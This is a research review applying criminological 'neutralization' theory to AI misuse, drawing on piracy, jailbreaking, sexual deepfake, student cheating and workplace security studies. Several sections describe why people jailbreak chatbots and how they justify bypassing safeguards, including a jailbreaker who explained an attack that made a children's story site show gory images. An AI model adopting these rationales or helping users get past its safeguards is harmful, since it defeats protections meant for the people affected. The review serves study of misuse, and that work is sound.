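| Expected rewards | 0.265 | 0.161 to 0.364 |
| Excuses | 0.241 | 0.184 to 0.297 |
| Social influence in favour of piracy | 0.225 | 0.162 to 0.286 |
| Expected punishment | −0.175 | −0.246 to −0.102 |
| Belief that piracy is wrong | −0.127 | −0.197 to −0.055 |

A correlation of 0.24 is real but small. If excuses and piracy both followed a bell curve, about 58% of people who made more excuses than average would also pirate more than average, compared with 42% of those who made fewer. For low self-control, the figures would be about 66% and 34%. Excuses had a somewhat stronger link with piracy than expected punishment did, but the two ranges overlap when the minus sign is ignored, so these results don't show that excuses matter more.

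Excuses also predicted piracy better than the belief that piracy is wrong did. Lowry and colleagues take this to mean that campaigns should try to reduce excuses as well as appeal to morality. That makes sense if many pirates already accept that piracy is wrong but use excuses to do it anyway. The meta-analysis also linked excuses more strongly with software piracy than with piracy of other media, perhaps because people regard copying software as more criminal and so have more guilt to relieve. Among the students Morris and Higgins studied, however, the link was weaker for software than for other media.

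The results behind these averages varied widely. Some studies found no link between excuses and piracy, and a few found that people who made more excuses pirated less. Nearly all of the variation between the 59 results reflected real differences rather than chance. The average for low self-control is probably too high, because studies that used hypothetical scenarios found an implausible correlation of 0.948. Lowry and colleagues suspect this came from faulty methods. They used simple correlations, mostly from one-off surveys, so part of the 0.24 may be due to friends, habits or attitudes that go along with excuses.

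In *Explaining Digital Piracy*, Eisend (2019) combined 1,373 results from 174 studies in 36 countries into a single model. It includes four kinds of explanation: social influence and control, weighing outcomes, solving moral dilemmas, and reinforcement, which broadly means that people repeat what has rewarded them before. Together they accounted for 42% to 53% of the differences in people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and reinforcement was the strongest. Excuses fit most naturally under moral dilemmas, so the result suggests that many people pirate mainly because it has rewarded them before, regardless of how they excuse it.

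### From piracy to AI

Lowry and colleagues write that piracy needs little planning, is easy to commit anonymously and carries much less risk than traditional crime. Much of this also applies to jailbreaking a chatbot at home to get an erotic story. Both the pirate and the jailbreaker can act alone in a few minutes, and the only obvious victim is a large company.

Several of the excuses should carry over to AI use too. A user who bypasses a safeguard because it blocks too many harmless requests is reasoning much like a gamer who defies DRM. Students with an essay due can plead necessity, and employees can say they broke the rules for the team. Excuses about price fit less well, since many AI users have a free account or already pay for one. A paying subscriber may instead feel entitled to whatever the model can produce. These are predictions from research on piracy, not findings about AI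 users.

A chatbot company can log every prompt under the user's account, whereas the pirates Brown observed thought hardly anyone was watching. AI users who know about the logs may think they are more likely to lose their accounts, and that fear could restrain some people whose excuses have already removed their guilt. The logs could also improve the research, because a provider could compare users' excuses with what they typed, while nearly all the piracy studies relied on self-reports.

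Some AI violations also injure a particular person, and the piracy results are a poor guide to these. Pirates can deny injury with some plausibility because, as Brown accepts, musicians earn most of their income from concerts, though he doesn't think this justifies taking their recordings. Someone who makes a fake sexual image of a classmate knows whom it could hurt. "The company is rich enough" doesn't address that harm, so the person would need a different excuse or would have to avoid thinking about the classmate.

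Piracy also differs from AI misuse in what the user obtains. A pirated song is the same song that other people bought, and what's wrong is not paying for it. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous even if the user paid for them or was only curious. A measure that persuaded a tenth of pirates to stop would be a modest success for a record company, but the same reduction in requests for weapons instructions would be worth much less if only the curious users stopped.

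The piracy studies are therefore most useful for rules whose violation seems to hurt only the provider, and for hobbyists and ordinary users rather than professional offenders. Even in these cases, a provider would first need to know how many of its users accept the rule. About nine in ten students in Ingram and Hinduja's survey approved of illegal downloading. If users feel the same way about breaking a ban on erotic fiction, few of them will need an excuse to do it.

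## How do jailbreakers and makers of sexual deepfakes justify what they do?

Most of the direct evidence on how AI users excuse themselves comes from interviews and forum posts, with a few surveys. It mainly concerns jailbreakers and people who make sexual deepfakes (fake sexual images or videos of real people). Jailbreakers break a company's rule, often without affecting anyone else, whereas deepfake makers use the likeness of someone who never agreed to it.

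### Why people jailbreak

In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) report a 2024 survey of 906 British adults who used chatbots at least once a week. About a quarter had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused, which is similar to jailbreaking. Exploring the chatbot's limits, entertainment and looking for information were about equally common reasons.

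The question was broad, though. A user who tries again after a chatbot refuses an innocent medical question counts as jailbreaking in this survey, but probably breaks no rule. Grosse and Ebert also asked about motives rather than guilt, so the answers can't show how many of these users felt they had anything to excuse.

Enthusiasts have explained themselves at greater length. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, a preprint later published in *PLOS ONE*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 of them by video in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. The researchers approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each interviewee to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, engineers, students, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. At least 24 of the 28 were men.

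Most of them jailbroke models mainly because they enjoyed it. One said "it has become a game to try to jailbreak". Another would get absorbed in trial and error for an hour or two without having planned to. A former improv comedian liked publishing the results and playing off the responses. Fortune's *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails* (2023) also described jailbreakers who treat it as a game, and VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* compared jailbreakers to the hobbyists who used to unlock iPhones.

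Some interviewees broke safeguards because they tested models for a living, one because he hoped to be hired to do it, and many liked the attention on social media. Many were also worried about AI. One believed that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not have his models under control, because they would "break down immediately" against a clever opponent, and he wanted the public to understand this. The interviewee could therefore see breaking the safeguards as a public service.

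Few of these reasons for jailbreaking sound like excuses, perhaps partly because of whom the researchers interviewed. People who test a model for its developer have permission, and people who post their jailbreaks publicly are probably not ashamed of them. Inie and colleagues describe jailbreaking as non-malicious, but they studied people who share jailbreaks openly, and they accept that nobody was likely to confess to a crime. Their interviews are a poor guide to people who jailbreak in private because they want the forbidden output.

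The interviewees also faced very little disapproval, so they had little reason to prepare a defence. Only one recalled any criticism of what he had posted, which came once, from someone who wished he had not publicized the jailbreaks. Apart from that, fellow enthusiasts offered ideas and encouragement.

A few hints suggest that some interviewees cared how the activity looked. Only two called it "jailbreaking", while six said "prompt engineering" and others preferred words like "alchemy" or "spellcasting". These could be euphemisms in Bandura's sense, but the activity was so new that it had no settled name, so this is weak evidence. A better example is the man who said he wanted to "subjugate" AI systems and later asked the researchers not to attach his name to the remark. Like the drug sellers who would not call themselves dealers, he seems to have been protecting his image, though not apologizing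 for anything he had done.

### Objections on principle

Some well-known jailbreakers openly say that the safeguards are wrong. Web Directions' *Jailbreaking AGI* summarizes a podcast in which one of them, known as Pliny the Liberator, stresses freedom of information and transparency because he thinks AI models are becoming an extension of billions of people's minds. According to Index.vn's *AI manipulation*, David McCarthy, who runs an online community of about 9,000 people interested in hacking AI, argues that safety filters can make AI less truthful.

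These look like sincere objections by the tests described earlier. Both men reject the restrictions in general and want other people to have the same freedom. But they have public reputations to keep up, so the reasons they give interviewers may be more principled than the ones that first drew them in. Nobody has checked how many of the 9,000 people in McCarthy's community agree with him. Many may have joined to get something a chatbot refused them.

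Scholars can read their own principles into jailbreaking. *The intersection of artificial stupidity, creativity and ethics (2026)* interprets stories about jailbreaks as a creative practice in a culture shaped by algorithms. This interpretation is based on texts, and someone who jailbroke a model just to get a rude limerick may not see their motives that way.

One jailbreaker felt guilty about how he treated the chatbot itself, which the objections do not cover. Index.vn also describes a researcher, Tagliabue, who said that a chatbot sometimes appeared to beg him to stop. This made him feel as though he were harming a real being, and he sought psychological help for problems that he linked to the work. He felt this way even though he was finding weaknesses before criminals could exploit them, which is about as good a justification as a jailbreaker can have.

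Jailbreakers also give reasons in their prompts to the AI system, but they may not believe these reasons themselves. Someone who tells a chatbot that they need an answer for a school project may be a student, or may only expect the claim to work. A neutralization, by contrast, has to persuade the person who uses it. A provider that searched its logs for justifications would therefore learn which claims users expect to work on a model. To learn how users justify breaking the rule to themselves, it would have to ask them in a setting where their answer can't get them the output.

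### Who makes sexual deepfakes, and why

Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed 7,231 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States for an article in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, reports that 3.2% said they had made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake of another adult without permission. The rate was 6.1% in Britain, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the United States. The overall figure is lower than the average of the three, probably because the researchers gave more weight to the United States, which has the most people.

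People who made deepfakes most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or to show off. Those who shared them most often said it was for fun or as a joke. But 22% of makers and 26% of sharers said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation, and 12% of makers and 20% of sharers said they did it for money. These percentages probably come from fewer than 300 people, all of whom were willing to admit to abuse in a survey. "As a joke" is also a more comfortable answer than "to humiliate her", so the true share of hostile motives may be higher.

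The survey differs from other sources on who the targets are. Of the people who had shared deepfakes, 56% reported sharing images of men and 41% images of women. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace (2024)* found that women made up more than 95% of the people most often depicted on MrDeepFakes, once the most prominent site for sexual deepfakes. The site specialized in celebrity pornography, while the survey also counted crude pictures that men send around to embarrass a friend. People who call deepfakes harmless may therefore be thinking of a different kind than their critics are.

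Most people seem to think that making sexual deepfakes of others is wrong. In a 2024 American survey by Natalie Grace Brigham and colleagues, most respondents found it unacceptable, although they were more tolerant of searching for such images and viewing them. Those who found making them acceptable most often said that it did little harm. If the makers share the majority's view, they have some guilt to neutralize, unlike the many students who saw nothing wrong with downloading music.

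### Explaining away the victim

For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Flynn, Powell and colleagues interviewed ten people in Australia who had made sexual deepfakes and 15 people who had been victims of deepfakes or threats to make them. A recruitment company found the participants in June 2024 through its database of people willing to take part in research. Eight of the ten perpetrators were men, and their ages ranged from 22 to 53. The researchers gave participants pseudonyms and compared what they said with the techniques Sykes and Matza described.

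Many perpetrators denied that they had hurt anyone. Luca made fake pictures of male friends in sexual situations with other men for their stag parties, and had some printed on T-shirts. Idris made images of a friend whom others were already teasing for seeming gay. He thought a deepfake was harmful if someone made it look real to damage a person's reputation, and harmless if it was clearly a joke. This distinction may be reasonable, but he drew it in a way that excused his own conduct, and he did not mention asking his friend.

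Another way to deny the injury is to point out that the picture is fake. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization that studies online harms, describes this argument in posts on 4chan, an anonymous message board. One user compared AI tools that undress people in photographs to Photoshop, and argued that the result can't be illegal because the naked version does not exist. Flynn and colleagues note that, until new legislation in 2023, the authorities in England and Wales also used the fact that the images were fake to justify leaving deepfakes out of the law on intimate images.

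The harm of a sexual deepfake does not depend on whether people believe it is real. *Engagement in Deepfake Pornography (2026)* points out that a fabricated sexual image can set off the same shaming and ostracism that women face over their real sexual lives. A maker who says "everyone knows it's fake" is responding to an objection about deception, when the person in the picture may be objecting to the humiliation.

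Perpetrators who wanted revenge meant to cause injury, so they couldn't easily deny it and tended to blame the victim instead. Eugene set up false profiles of his former partner on three dating apps and filled them with sexual deepfakes, avoiding any pictures that someone could trace back to him. He said the man had cheated on him and deserved it. He also said he wouldn't do this to just anyone, which suggests that he accepted the general rule but made an exception.

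In another case, up to 20 members of an online group edited and shared pictures from the OnlyFans account of a member's former girlfriend. A couple of people raised concerns, according to Deon, who took part, but the group decided that she was "fair game" because she had put the pictures online herself. ISD found 4chan users making a similar argument and describing women as "asking for it". This reasoning wrongly treats agreeing to sell a picture as agreeing to let strangers alter it.

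Deon's account is also unusual evidence of when people make excuses. His group made the excuse in response to an objection, apparently while members were still editing and sharing. It may have helped them continue, but it doesn't explain why they started.

Flynn and colleagues also found perpetrators who denied responsibility by blaming the technology for making it so easy, but the quotations they give are less clear. Deon said, "It's easy", and another man, Malik, was surprised by how simple it was and found it "quite scary". Either remark could simply describe the tools. It would be an excuse only if it suggested that the tool, rather than the person, was at fault.

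Jesse gave a better example of denying responsibility. He shared sexual deepfakes of an employee after their relationship ended, including in a group her adult daughter belonged to. He knew this could do harm, but said he would not normally hurt anybody and had felt "out of control" with anger. He also called the images "art", which Flynn and colleagues treat as both a denial of injury and an appeal to higher loyalties, although Jesse named no group or cause he was being loyal to.

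Friends were an important part of both the motive and the justification. Louis said his friends were "in awe" of the deepfakes he made and that nobody told him not to send them. He insisted that the deepfakes weren't against women and that he was proud of the skill involved. Seven of the ten perpetrators had also shared real intimate images or committed similar abuse without AI. For them, deepfakes may have been a new form of something their friends already accepted.

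The perpetrators rarely condemned their condemners, though a few thought that calling their behaviour abuse was oversensitive. This may be because they had faced little condemnation. None of the ten had suffered a legal penalty. Three victims had tried to report the abuse to the police, who took no action, and one officer advised deleting the photo.

Victims sometimes played down the harm too. One, Emilia, called what had happened to her "a very stupid joke that went too far", and others pointed out that nobody had hurt them physically. Flynn and colleagues think this may have helped them cope. Perpetrators can use the same words to excuse themselves, so researchers who collect statements from forums without knowing who wrote them could easily mix the two up.

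The ten people interviewed cannot represent everyone who makes deepfakes. They had signed up for research, were willing to talk about abuse they had committed, and received a small payment for taking part. All of them had shared the deepfakes they made, so the interviews leave out people who keep theirs secret.

### Guilt, excitement and status

Reddit posts provide some evidence about people who kept their deepfakes to themselves. Le and Döring (2026), in *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, analysed 134 posts about particular cases, 30 of them by perpetrators. They then examined seven discussions in detail, including two started by a perpetrator.

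In one post, a young man wrote that he had made sexual deepfakes of a woman he liked. He said he had neither shared nor kept them, but he felt so guilty that he had thought about suicide. He mentioned low self-esteem, past bullying and a romantic rejection. Sykes and Matza might call these explanations denials of responsibility, but he still felt guilty and condemned himself harshly. They may be closer to the explanations that Maruna and Copes defended, which help a person return to following the rule. Commenters saw his remorse as a good sign and encouraged him to improve himself.

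The other man was excited about the deepfakes he made of his female friends and said he was addicted. The addiction might be an excuse, but he hardly apologizes in the post. Many commenters asked which tool he used, and some explained how to get similar results. The two men received very different replies, which largely matched the attitude of each post. Someone looking for permission on Reddit can probably get it by writing in the right tone.

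Commenters sometimes made excuses for the perpetrator. When a woman wrote that her boyfriend had secretly made deepfakes of her, a few people replied that it wasn't really wrong because he was already intimate with her, or that he was just curious about the technology. Le and Döring chose the threads with the most information and comments, so such replies may be less common elsewhere. They also did not check whether the posts were invented.

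A person who keeps the images secret can tell himself that the victim will never know, but the secret can come out. In 54 of the 134 Reddit posts, the writer had learned that a current or former partner was making deepfakes, often of friends or acquaintances. People write such posts only after the secret comes out, so the posts can't show how often that happens, but it clearly isn't rare.

On 4chan, many users seem to feel no need for an excuse. ISD analysed 109,972 posts from more than 30 platforms between December 2025 and March 2026, and looked closely at deepfake requests on 4chan. Some users wanted sexual images of women they knew, and others wanted to punish someone. One asked for images of a teacher, hoping to get her fired. Users who fulfilled these requests earned titles such as "wizard", and some said they did it for approval.

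ISD concludes that power and control are more fundamental to this activity than sexual desire. Its examples are disturbing, but it doesn't report how many posts expressed each motive or justification. It does report that three common insults for women appeared in at most 860 of 36,203 posts on 4chan, X and Bluesky (about 2%), which offers only modest support for its conclusion. However, a request can be degrading without containing an insult, and ISD could not see private groups, where people may speak differently.

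The makers and promoters of these tools may also shape the excuses. ISD found articles that recommended apps for undressing women and then advised readers to use them ethically, with pictures of themselves or of people who had agreed. Advertising for such tools mentioned "any woman" and "ex-girlfriends", but the articles' advice can let readers use the apps with a clear conscience.

MrDeepFakes also had rules that let its members see themselves as people with standards, much like the limits that delinquents set on whom they would rob. It allowed deepfakes only of celebrities, whom it defined by their number of followers, and banned "negative" depictions. But of the 1,942 people whom the researchers looked up, 271 did not meet the site's definition of a celebrity, and 29 had no online presence that the researchers could find. About 2.4% of the videos included scenes of rape, abuse or humiliation.

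Some customers of the site also described paying for a deepfake as contributing art to the community. This presents the buyer as a patron and almost ignores the woman in the video. Timmerman and colleagues had earlier found that the community came to distrust the media and mainstream platforms after Reddit banned its original forum. People who feel persecuted can easily condemn their condemners, so this technique, which Flynn and colleagues rarely heard in interviews, may be more common in groups like this one. The site shut down in May 2025 after a service provider withdrew (*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, 2026).

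### Sorting six statements

The table sorts six statements from the two interview studies into motives, excuses and sincere objections. A motive only explains why the act was attractive.

| Statement | Who said it | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" | A jailbreaker interviewed by Inie and colleagues | Motive | It explains the appeal and doesn't mention a rule or blame. |
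| "I don't think we care if an AI says racist things." | The jailbreaker who wanted to expose weak safeguards | Objection | He disputes that the restriction matters, whoever breaks it, and he takes other dangers from AI seriously. |
| "I didn't attack it myself. I explained the attack to them" | A jailbreaker, about a children's story website that ended up showing gory pictures | Possibly an excuse | He thinks the result was inappropriate and attributes the act to someone else. He may also just be describing what happened. |
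| "You just want to see what's possible." | Nova, a deepfake maker interviewed by Flynn and colleagues | Motive | Curiosity explains the act, but not why it was acceptable to use a real person. |
| "So, he deserved this." | Eugene, about his former partner | Excuse, and also a motive | He makes an exception for one man to a rule he otherwise accepts. The grievance is also why he did it. |
| "I don't see it as a problem" | Deon, about editing a woman's OnlyFans pictures | Probably an objection | He applies it to such pictures generally. But he also called his behaviour immature, so he may have talked himself into this view. |

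Asking one more question could change some of these verdicts. If Deon said he would be furious to find an edited picture of his sister, his view would look much more like an excuse. A motive can also become an excuse when someone offers it in reply to criticism. "I was only curious" explains the act if the question was "Why did you do it?", but someone who says it in reply to "How could you do that to her?" is asking for forgiveness.

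### How the two groups compare

Jailbreakers and deepfake makers often want the same things. Nova described a "God like buzz" at being able to create a sexual deepfake, which is close to what jailbreakers enjoy when a jailbreak finally works. People in both groups also like to impress others with their skill. Motives alone would barely distinguish someone who tricks a chatbot into writing a rude poem from someone who puts a colleague's face on a pornographic video.

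Jailbreakers and makers of sexual deepfakes have different things to justify. A jailbreaker can often say truthfully that nobody was hurt, and someone who believes that has little guilt to relieve. One of Inie's interviewees asked who would care about a rude answer that only the user sees, but added that it becomes a problem once it affects other people.

The claim that nobody was hurt becomes weaker when a jailbreaker publishes the method. He can't know who will use it, and MrDeepFakes members got around protections that developers built into their tools to prevent abuse. Someone who publishes a workaround may never see the resulting images, so his case fits Sykes and Matza's weaker form of denying the victim, in which the victim is absent or unknown.

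Sexual deepfakes have identifiable victims, and how a maker justifies what he did depends largely on why he made the image. Those who were joking say it did no harm, those who wanted revenge say the victim deserved it, and some of the men on 4chan don't seem to think about her at all. Hearing how much the victim suffered might change the mind of someone who thought it was a joke, but it would only confirm to someone who wanted her to suffer that he had succeeded.

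## Do excuses predict AI misuse by students and employees?

Students who accept more excuses report more cheating with AI, and employees who accept more excuses say they are more willing to break their company's security rules. The surveys that found this are the closest thing to a quantitative test of neutralization theory on AI users, but they cover the rules of schools and employers, which usually carry heavier penalties than AI providers' usage policies. The employee studies are even less direct evidence because most are about things like passwords and USB drives.

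### Students

*AI's learning paradox* (Theoharakis, Mylonopoulos and Papadopoulou, 2025) surveyed 226 graduate business students in Britain between April and July 2024. Their average age was 31, and 39% had full-time jobs. In the study, misconduct meant leaving AI-generated content undisclosed, rewording it to evade detection, or knowingly breaking the university's policy.

Moral disengagement and AI misconduct had a correlation of 0.59, far higher than the average of 0.24 between excuses and piracy. But moral disengagement's standardized coefficient fell to 0.19 once the analysis accounted for other factors. The strongest of these was habit, such as a student automatically turning to AI when a deadline approaches, with a coefficient of 0.38. Past cheating without AI also had a coefficient of 0.19.

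Some of these students may therefore have needed no excuse, because they had stopped thinking about what they were doing. That would fit Eisend's finding that people pirate mainly because it has rewarded them before. But habit and moral disengagement were closely related, with a correlation of 0.59, so the analysis can't separate their contributions very reliably. Most students also admitted to little misconduct (the average was 1.63 on a scale from 1 to 5), so the results depend heavily on the minority who admitted to more.

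Moral disengagement was more closely linked to misconduct among students who were good at writing prompts. Theoharakis and colleagues think this is because skilled users can produce work that is harder to detect. Morally disengaged students with high grades were also more likely to look for ways to cheat with AI, but they did not report more actual cheating. The researchers suggest that AI puts pressure on top students by letting weaker classmates catch up.

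*Cheating with ChatGPT and Techniques of Neutralization* (Hawdon, Costello and Reichelmann, 2025) found a similar pattern among American undergraduates. Students who accepted excuses for cheating had cheated more often in the past year and were more likely to cheat with AI tools. The same was true of students who accepted excuses for online misbehaviour in general and those whose friends broke rules. Low self-control was associated with a higher likelihood of cheating with AI, but not with how often students had cheated.

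Hawdon and colleagues also found that students who felt more guilt cheated less. Neutralization theory depends on this link, because an excuse that removes guilt can only matter if guilt was holding the person back. But a student who feels little guilt may have excused it away or may never have thought that using ChatGPT was wrong.

In *Examining business students' intentions to misuse ChatGPT*, Goyal, Chauhan and Motiwalla (2026) compared the influence of excuses and deterrents in a survey of 413 business students in India. Every excuse they tested was associated with a stronger intention to misuse ChatGPT for assignments. Students had weaker intentions if they expected a severe official punishment, felt sure they would be ashamed, or thought the misuse was morally wrong. Overall, excuses had more influence than these deterrents. Men were more inclined than women to make excuses and less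 responsive to the deterrents.

All 413 students in Goyal and colleagues' study had already used ChatGPT for their assignments, so the sample excludes students who avoided it on principle. Moral beliefs may have the strongest effect on those students. The study also measured students' intentions rather than their behavior.

In Flutti, Travaini and colleagues' *Neutralization techniques and academic dishonesty among Italian university students* (2026), the correlation between excuses and cheating was even higher, at 0.63. The 205 students in Italy answered questions about cheating in general, including plagiarism and exams, so the result is not specifically about AI. The researchers describe their cheating scale as a measure of frequency, but its answers ran from "I would never do it" to "I would do it regularly", so students could easily have read it as a question about what they would be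 willing to do.

### Employees

Until 2010, researchers mostly explained why employees broke workplace security rules in terms of deterrence. That year, *Neutralization*, a journal article by Mikko Siponen and Anthony Vance, became the first to apply Sykes and Matza's theory to information security, and it tested excuses alongside sanctions.

Siponen and Vance gave employees in Finland short scenarios about violations that security experts had named as common. In one, a manager copies a customer database, including credit card numbers, to an unencrypted USB drive so that he can work while travelling. In another, an employee away on business shares his password with a colleague who needs a file. Respondents estimated the chance that they would do the same and rated how far they agreed with various excuses, such as that breaking a security policy is acceptable if it gets the work finished.

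To measure deterrence, the researchers asked how likely a sanction was and how much of a problem it would be, then multiplied the two answers to get the *p* × *S* of the simple deterrence model. Formal sanctions had a correlation of −0.28 with willingness to break the rules, informal sanctions −0.30 and shame −0.26. All six excuses had stronger correlations than these. The table shows these results alongside those from Italy.

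| Excuse | Correlation with cheating (students in Italy) | Correlation with willingness to break security rules (employees in Finland) |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Condemnation of the condemners | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Denial of injury | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Defence of necessity | Not measured separately | 0.57 |
| Metaphor of the ledger | Not measured separately | 0.55 |

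Denial of responsibility had the strongest correlation among the students and the weakest among the employees. The wording probably explains much of this difference. Siponen and Vance asked whether it was acceptable to break a policy that one didn't know about or didn't understand, but the companies in their stories had strict, explicit policies. Ignorance was therefore a poor excuse for Pekka, and needing to get the job done was a better one. The stories also mentioned that the violation would save the company time, which supplied some of the excuses. As with piracy, the ranking of excuses may depend more on the situation in the questionnaire than on the people who answered it.

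Vance, Siponen and Straub (2020), in *Effects of Sanctions, Moral Beliefs, and Neutralization on Information Security Policy Violations*, ran a similar test on 615 employees in 48 countries, all at one multinational company. About 12% of those who probably saw the invitation took part. Each employee read one of six stories about acts such as reading confidential documents or letting children play on a work laptop.

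| Predictor | Standardized coefficient for willingness to break the rule |
|---|---|
| Belief that the act is wrong | −0.47 |
| Excuses | 0.20 |
| Shame | −0.12 |
| Informal sanctions | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Formal sanctions | 0.01 (not significant) |

Informal sanctions did matter to employees with strongly collectivist values, who put the group's needs before their own. The effect of excuses didn't vary with any of the three cultural values measured.

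In the piracy research that Lowry and colleagues pooled, excuses predicted behaviour better than moral beliefs did, but here moral beliefs had more than twice the effect of excuses. This may be because Vance and colleagues asked whether it was right to do what the person in the story did, which is very close to asking whether the respondent would do it. Siponen and Vance's excuse questions, on which the later study built, were about security policy in general. The result also fits the distinction between excuses and sincere disagreement, because an employee who sees nothing wrong with sharing a password doesn't need an excuse.

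The survey found no effect from formal sanctions, but that doesn't mean the company could abolish them. Everyone surveyed worked for the same employer and presumably faced similar penalties, and comparing people who are all subject to a penalty reveals little about what it does.

Deterrence has nonetheless predicted compliance poorly across the wider literature. Researchers have studied it so often that Trang and Brendel (2019) devoted a whole meta-analysis to it, *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research*. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot, 2019) covered every kind of explanation, sorting 401 variables from 95 papers into 17 categories, and compared how well each predicted compliance. According to Vance and colleagues, moral beliefs were among the strongest predictors and deterrence was among the weakest. Cram and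 colleagues also criticized much of this literature for poor theoretical framing, so their ranking rests on studies they considered flawed.

### When excuses meet penalties

The studies so far treat excuses and sanctions as separate influences, but each may change the effect of the other. Prabhu and Dell (2025), in *The Nexus Between Sanctions and Neutralization in Information Security*, tested this by surveying 246 employees in Britain about using removable devices and opening unsafe links. They found that excuses weakened the effect of sanctions, but that strict sanctions could offset the effect of excuses. On this account, people with the most excuses respond least to the threat of sanctions, so an employer would need harsher sanctions to restrain them.

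Theoharakis and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Among students one standard deviation above average in moral disengagement, those who thought the university enforced its AI policy well reported less cheating. The coefficients imply a link of about −0.31 between perceived enforcement and cheating for these students, and a link close to zero for students one standard deviation below average.

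The British students' pattern fits the simple model of guilt and punishment. A student whose conscience already stops them from cheating doesn't need a threat, while one who has excused away the guilt has only the penalty to worry about. Prabhu and Dell's result would make sense if excuses also change how people see the penalty. An employee who thinks "nobody gets hurt" may expect the boss to agree and let the matter drop.

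The two surveys differ in their rules, their participants and what they measured, so they can't settle which account is right. Cheating also partly shapes how strong people think enforcement is. A student who has handed in three AI-written essays without consequences has good reason to think enforcement is weak.

On average, the students rated the clarity of their university's AI rules at 4.07 out of 5, but enforcement at only 2.94. Clear rules weakened the link between moral disengagement and misconduct only in combination with enforcement. The coefficients imply that the link was strongest, at about 0.45, among students who thought the rules were clear but poorly enforced. That may be because students who know the rule and expect to get away with breaking it most need an excuse. But this estimate depends on how three factors combine in a sample of 226, and it could easily change in another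 survey.

### Why the correlations may mislead

Almost all of these studies asked about excuses and violations in the same questionnaire, which can create a correlation by itself.

Suppose 200 students take a survey, and 100 are candid while the other 100 want to look respectable. Among the candid students, 80% agree that "everybody does it" and 80% say they might cheat. Among the others, 20% agree with the excuse and 20% say they might cheat. Within each group, the two answers are unrelated, so a candid student who accepts the excuse is no more likely to cheat than one who rejects it.

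When a researcher combines the groups, 68 of the 100 students who accept the excuse say they might cheat, compared with 32 of the 100 who reject it. The correlation is 0.36, and it comes entirely from differences in candour. The correlations in the student surveys are higher, at 0.59 and 0.63, so candour would have to have a very strong effect to explain them fully, though it could still explain a good part of them.

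Researchers try to rule out this problem, but their checks are limited. One common test checks whether a single factor accounts for most of the variation in people's answers. The largest factor in Siponen and Vance's data accounted for 37%, which passes the test but is not negligible. Siponen and Vance also ran a stricter test, which attributed only about 1% of the variation to the method of asking. For technical reasons, that test excluded the question about what respondents would do themselves, so it couldn't show whether candour had affected the most important answer.

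Statistical analysis of such data also can't show whether the excuse or the violation came first. Flutti and colleagues used excuses to predict cheating and then used cheating to predict excuses. Both analyses gave the same test statistic, 11.09, because swapping the two variables in a regression with the same controls never changes that number. The researchers rightly say that their data can't establish the direction of cause, but the second analysis adds no evidence that the influence runs both ways.

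Some evidence suggests that excuses are more than a style of answering questionnaires. *Neutralization Tendencies in Information Systems Security Violations* (King and Paul, 2024) cites research by John D'Arcy and Pei-Lee Teh, who studied employees frustrated and tired by security requirements and found that the same person's readiness to make excuses changes over time. A fixed tendency to agree with questionnaire statements would not produce that change, and the change also complicates the earlier suspicion that these questionnaires measure a lasting trait.

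Vestman (2020) raises a more basic objection in *Kriittinen analyysi neutralisoimisteorian soveltamisesta tietojärjestelmätieteessä*, a Finnish dissertation that Siponen supervised. She argues that security researchers have ignored the theory's central assumptions and so can't tell whether it explains employees' behaviour. One assumption is that people accept the rule they break, but an employee who agrees that it's fine to violate an unreasonable policy may believe that rather than be making an excuse. The employees Vestman interviewed about their own breaches did not necessarily use Sykes and Matza's techniques to justify them.

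### Shadow AI

Shadow AI is employees' use of AI tools that their employer has not approved. Much of the published data on it comes from companies that sell security software, which have an interest in making the problem look large. A better source is a survey that Nicole Gillespie and Steve Lockey of Melbourne Business School led with the consultancy KPMG. It began in November 2024 and covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025), including more than 32,000 workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*).

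In this survey, 58% of employees said they used AI at work. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that 44% admitted to using it in ways that broke their organization's policies, and that 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. More used free public tools (70%) than tools their employer provided (42%). One serious violation TechInformed mentions is uploading sensitive company information to public tools such as ChatGPT.

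In China, 56% said they had used AI in ways that broke policies or guidelines (KPMG, 2025), compared with 44% in KPMG's figures for Australia. The difference could reflect stricter rules, heavier AI use or greater willingness to admit violations, as well as actual differences in behavior.

It is unclear which rules these employees were breaking. Only 40% said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, according to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*, fewer than the 44% who admitted to breaking a policy. The two percentages may refer to different groups of people, or some employees may have used AI in ways that broke older rules, such as a confidentiality rule that never mentions AI. Employees who don't know a rule applies would report no violation, so the true rate could be higher than 44%.

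These figures also don't measure how many employees feel guilty. Some of the 61% who concealed their use may have thought they were doing something wrong, but others may have worried that a manager would think less of their work or give them more to do. Concealment is therefore weak evidence that employees accepted the rule.

Interviews give a better idea of the reasons, though only for a few people. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals about using generative AI at work. Of those whose employers banned it completely, three used it anyway on their personal laptops. One feared "lower productivity and being slower" without it. Another interviewee, whose employer allowed only certain models, was deliberately vague about their AI use and said, "I don't think that was a lie, but it was a beginner-friendly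 version".

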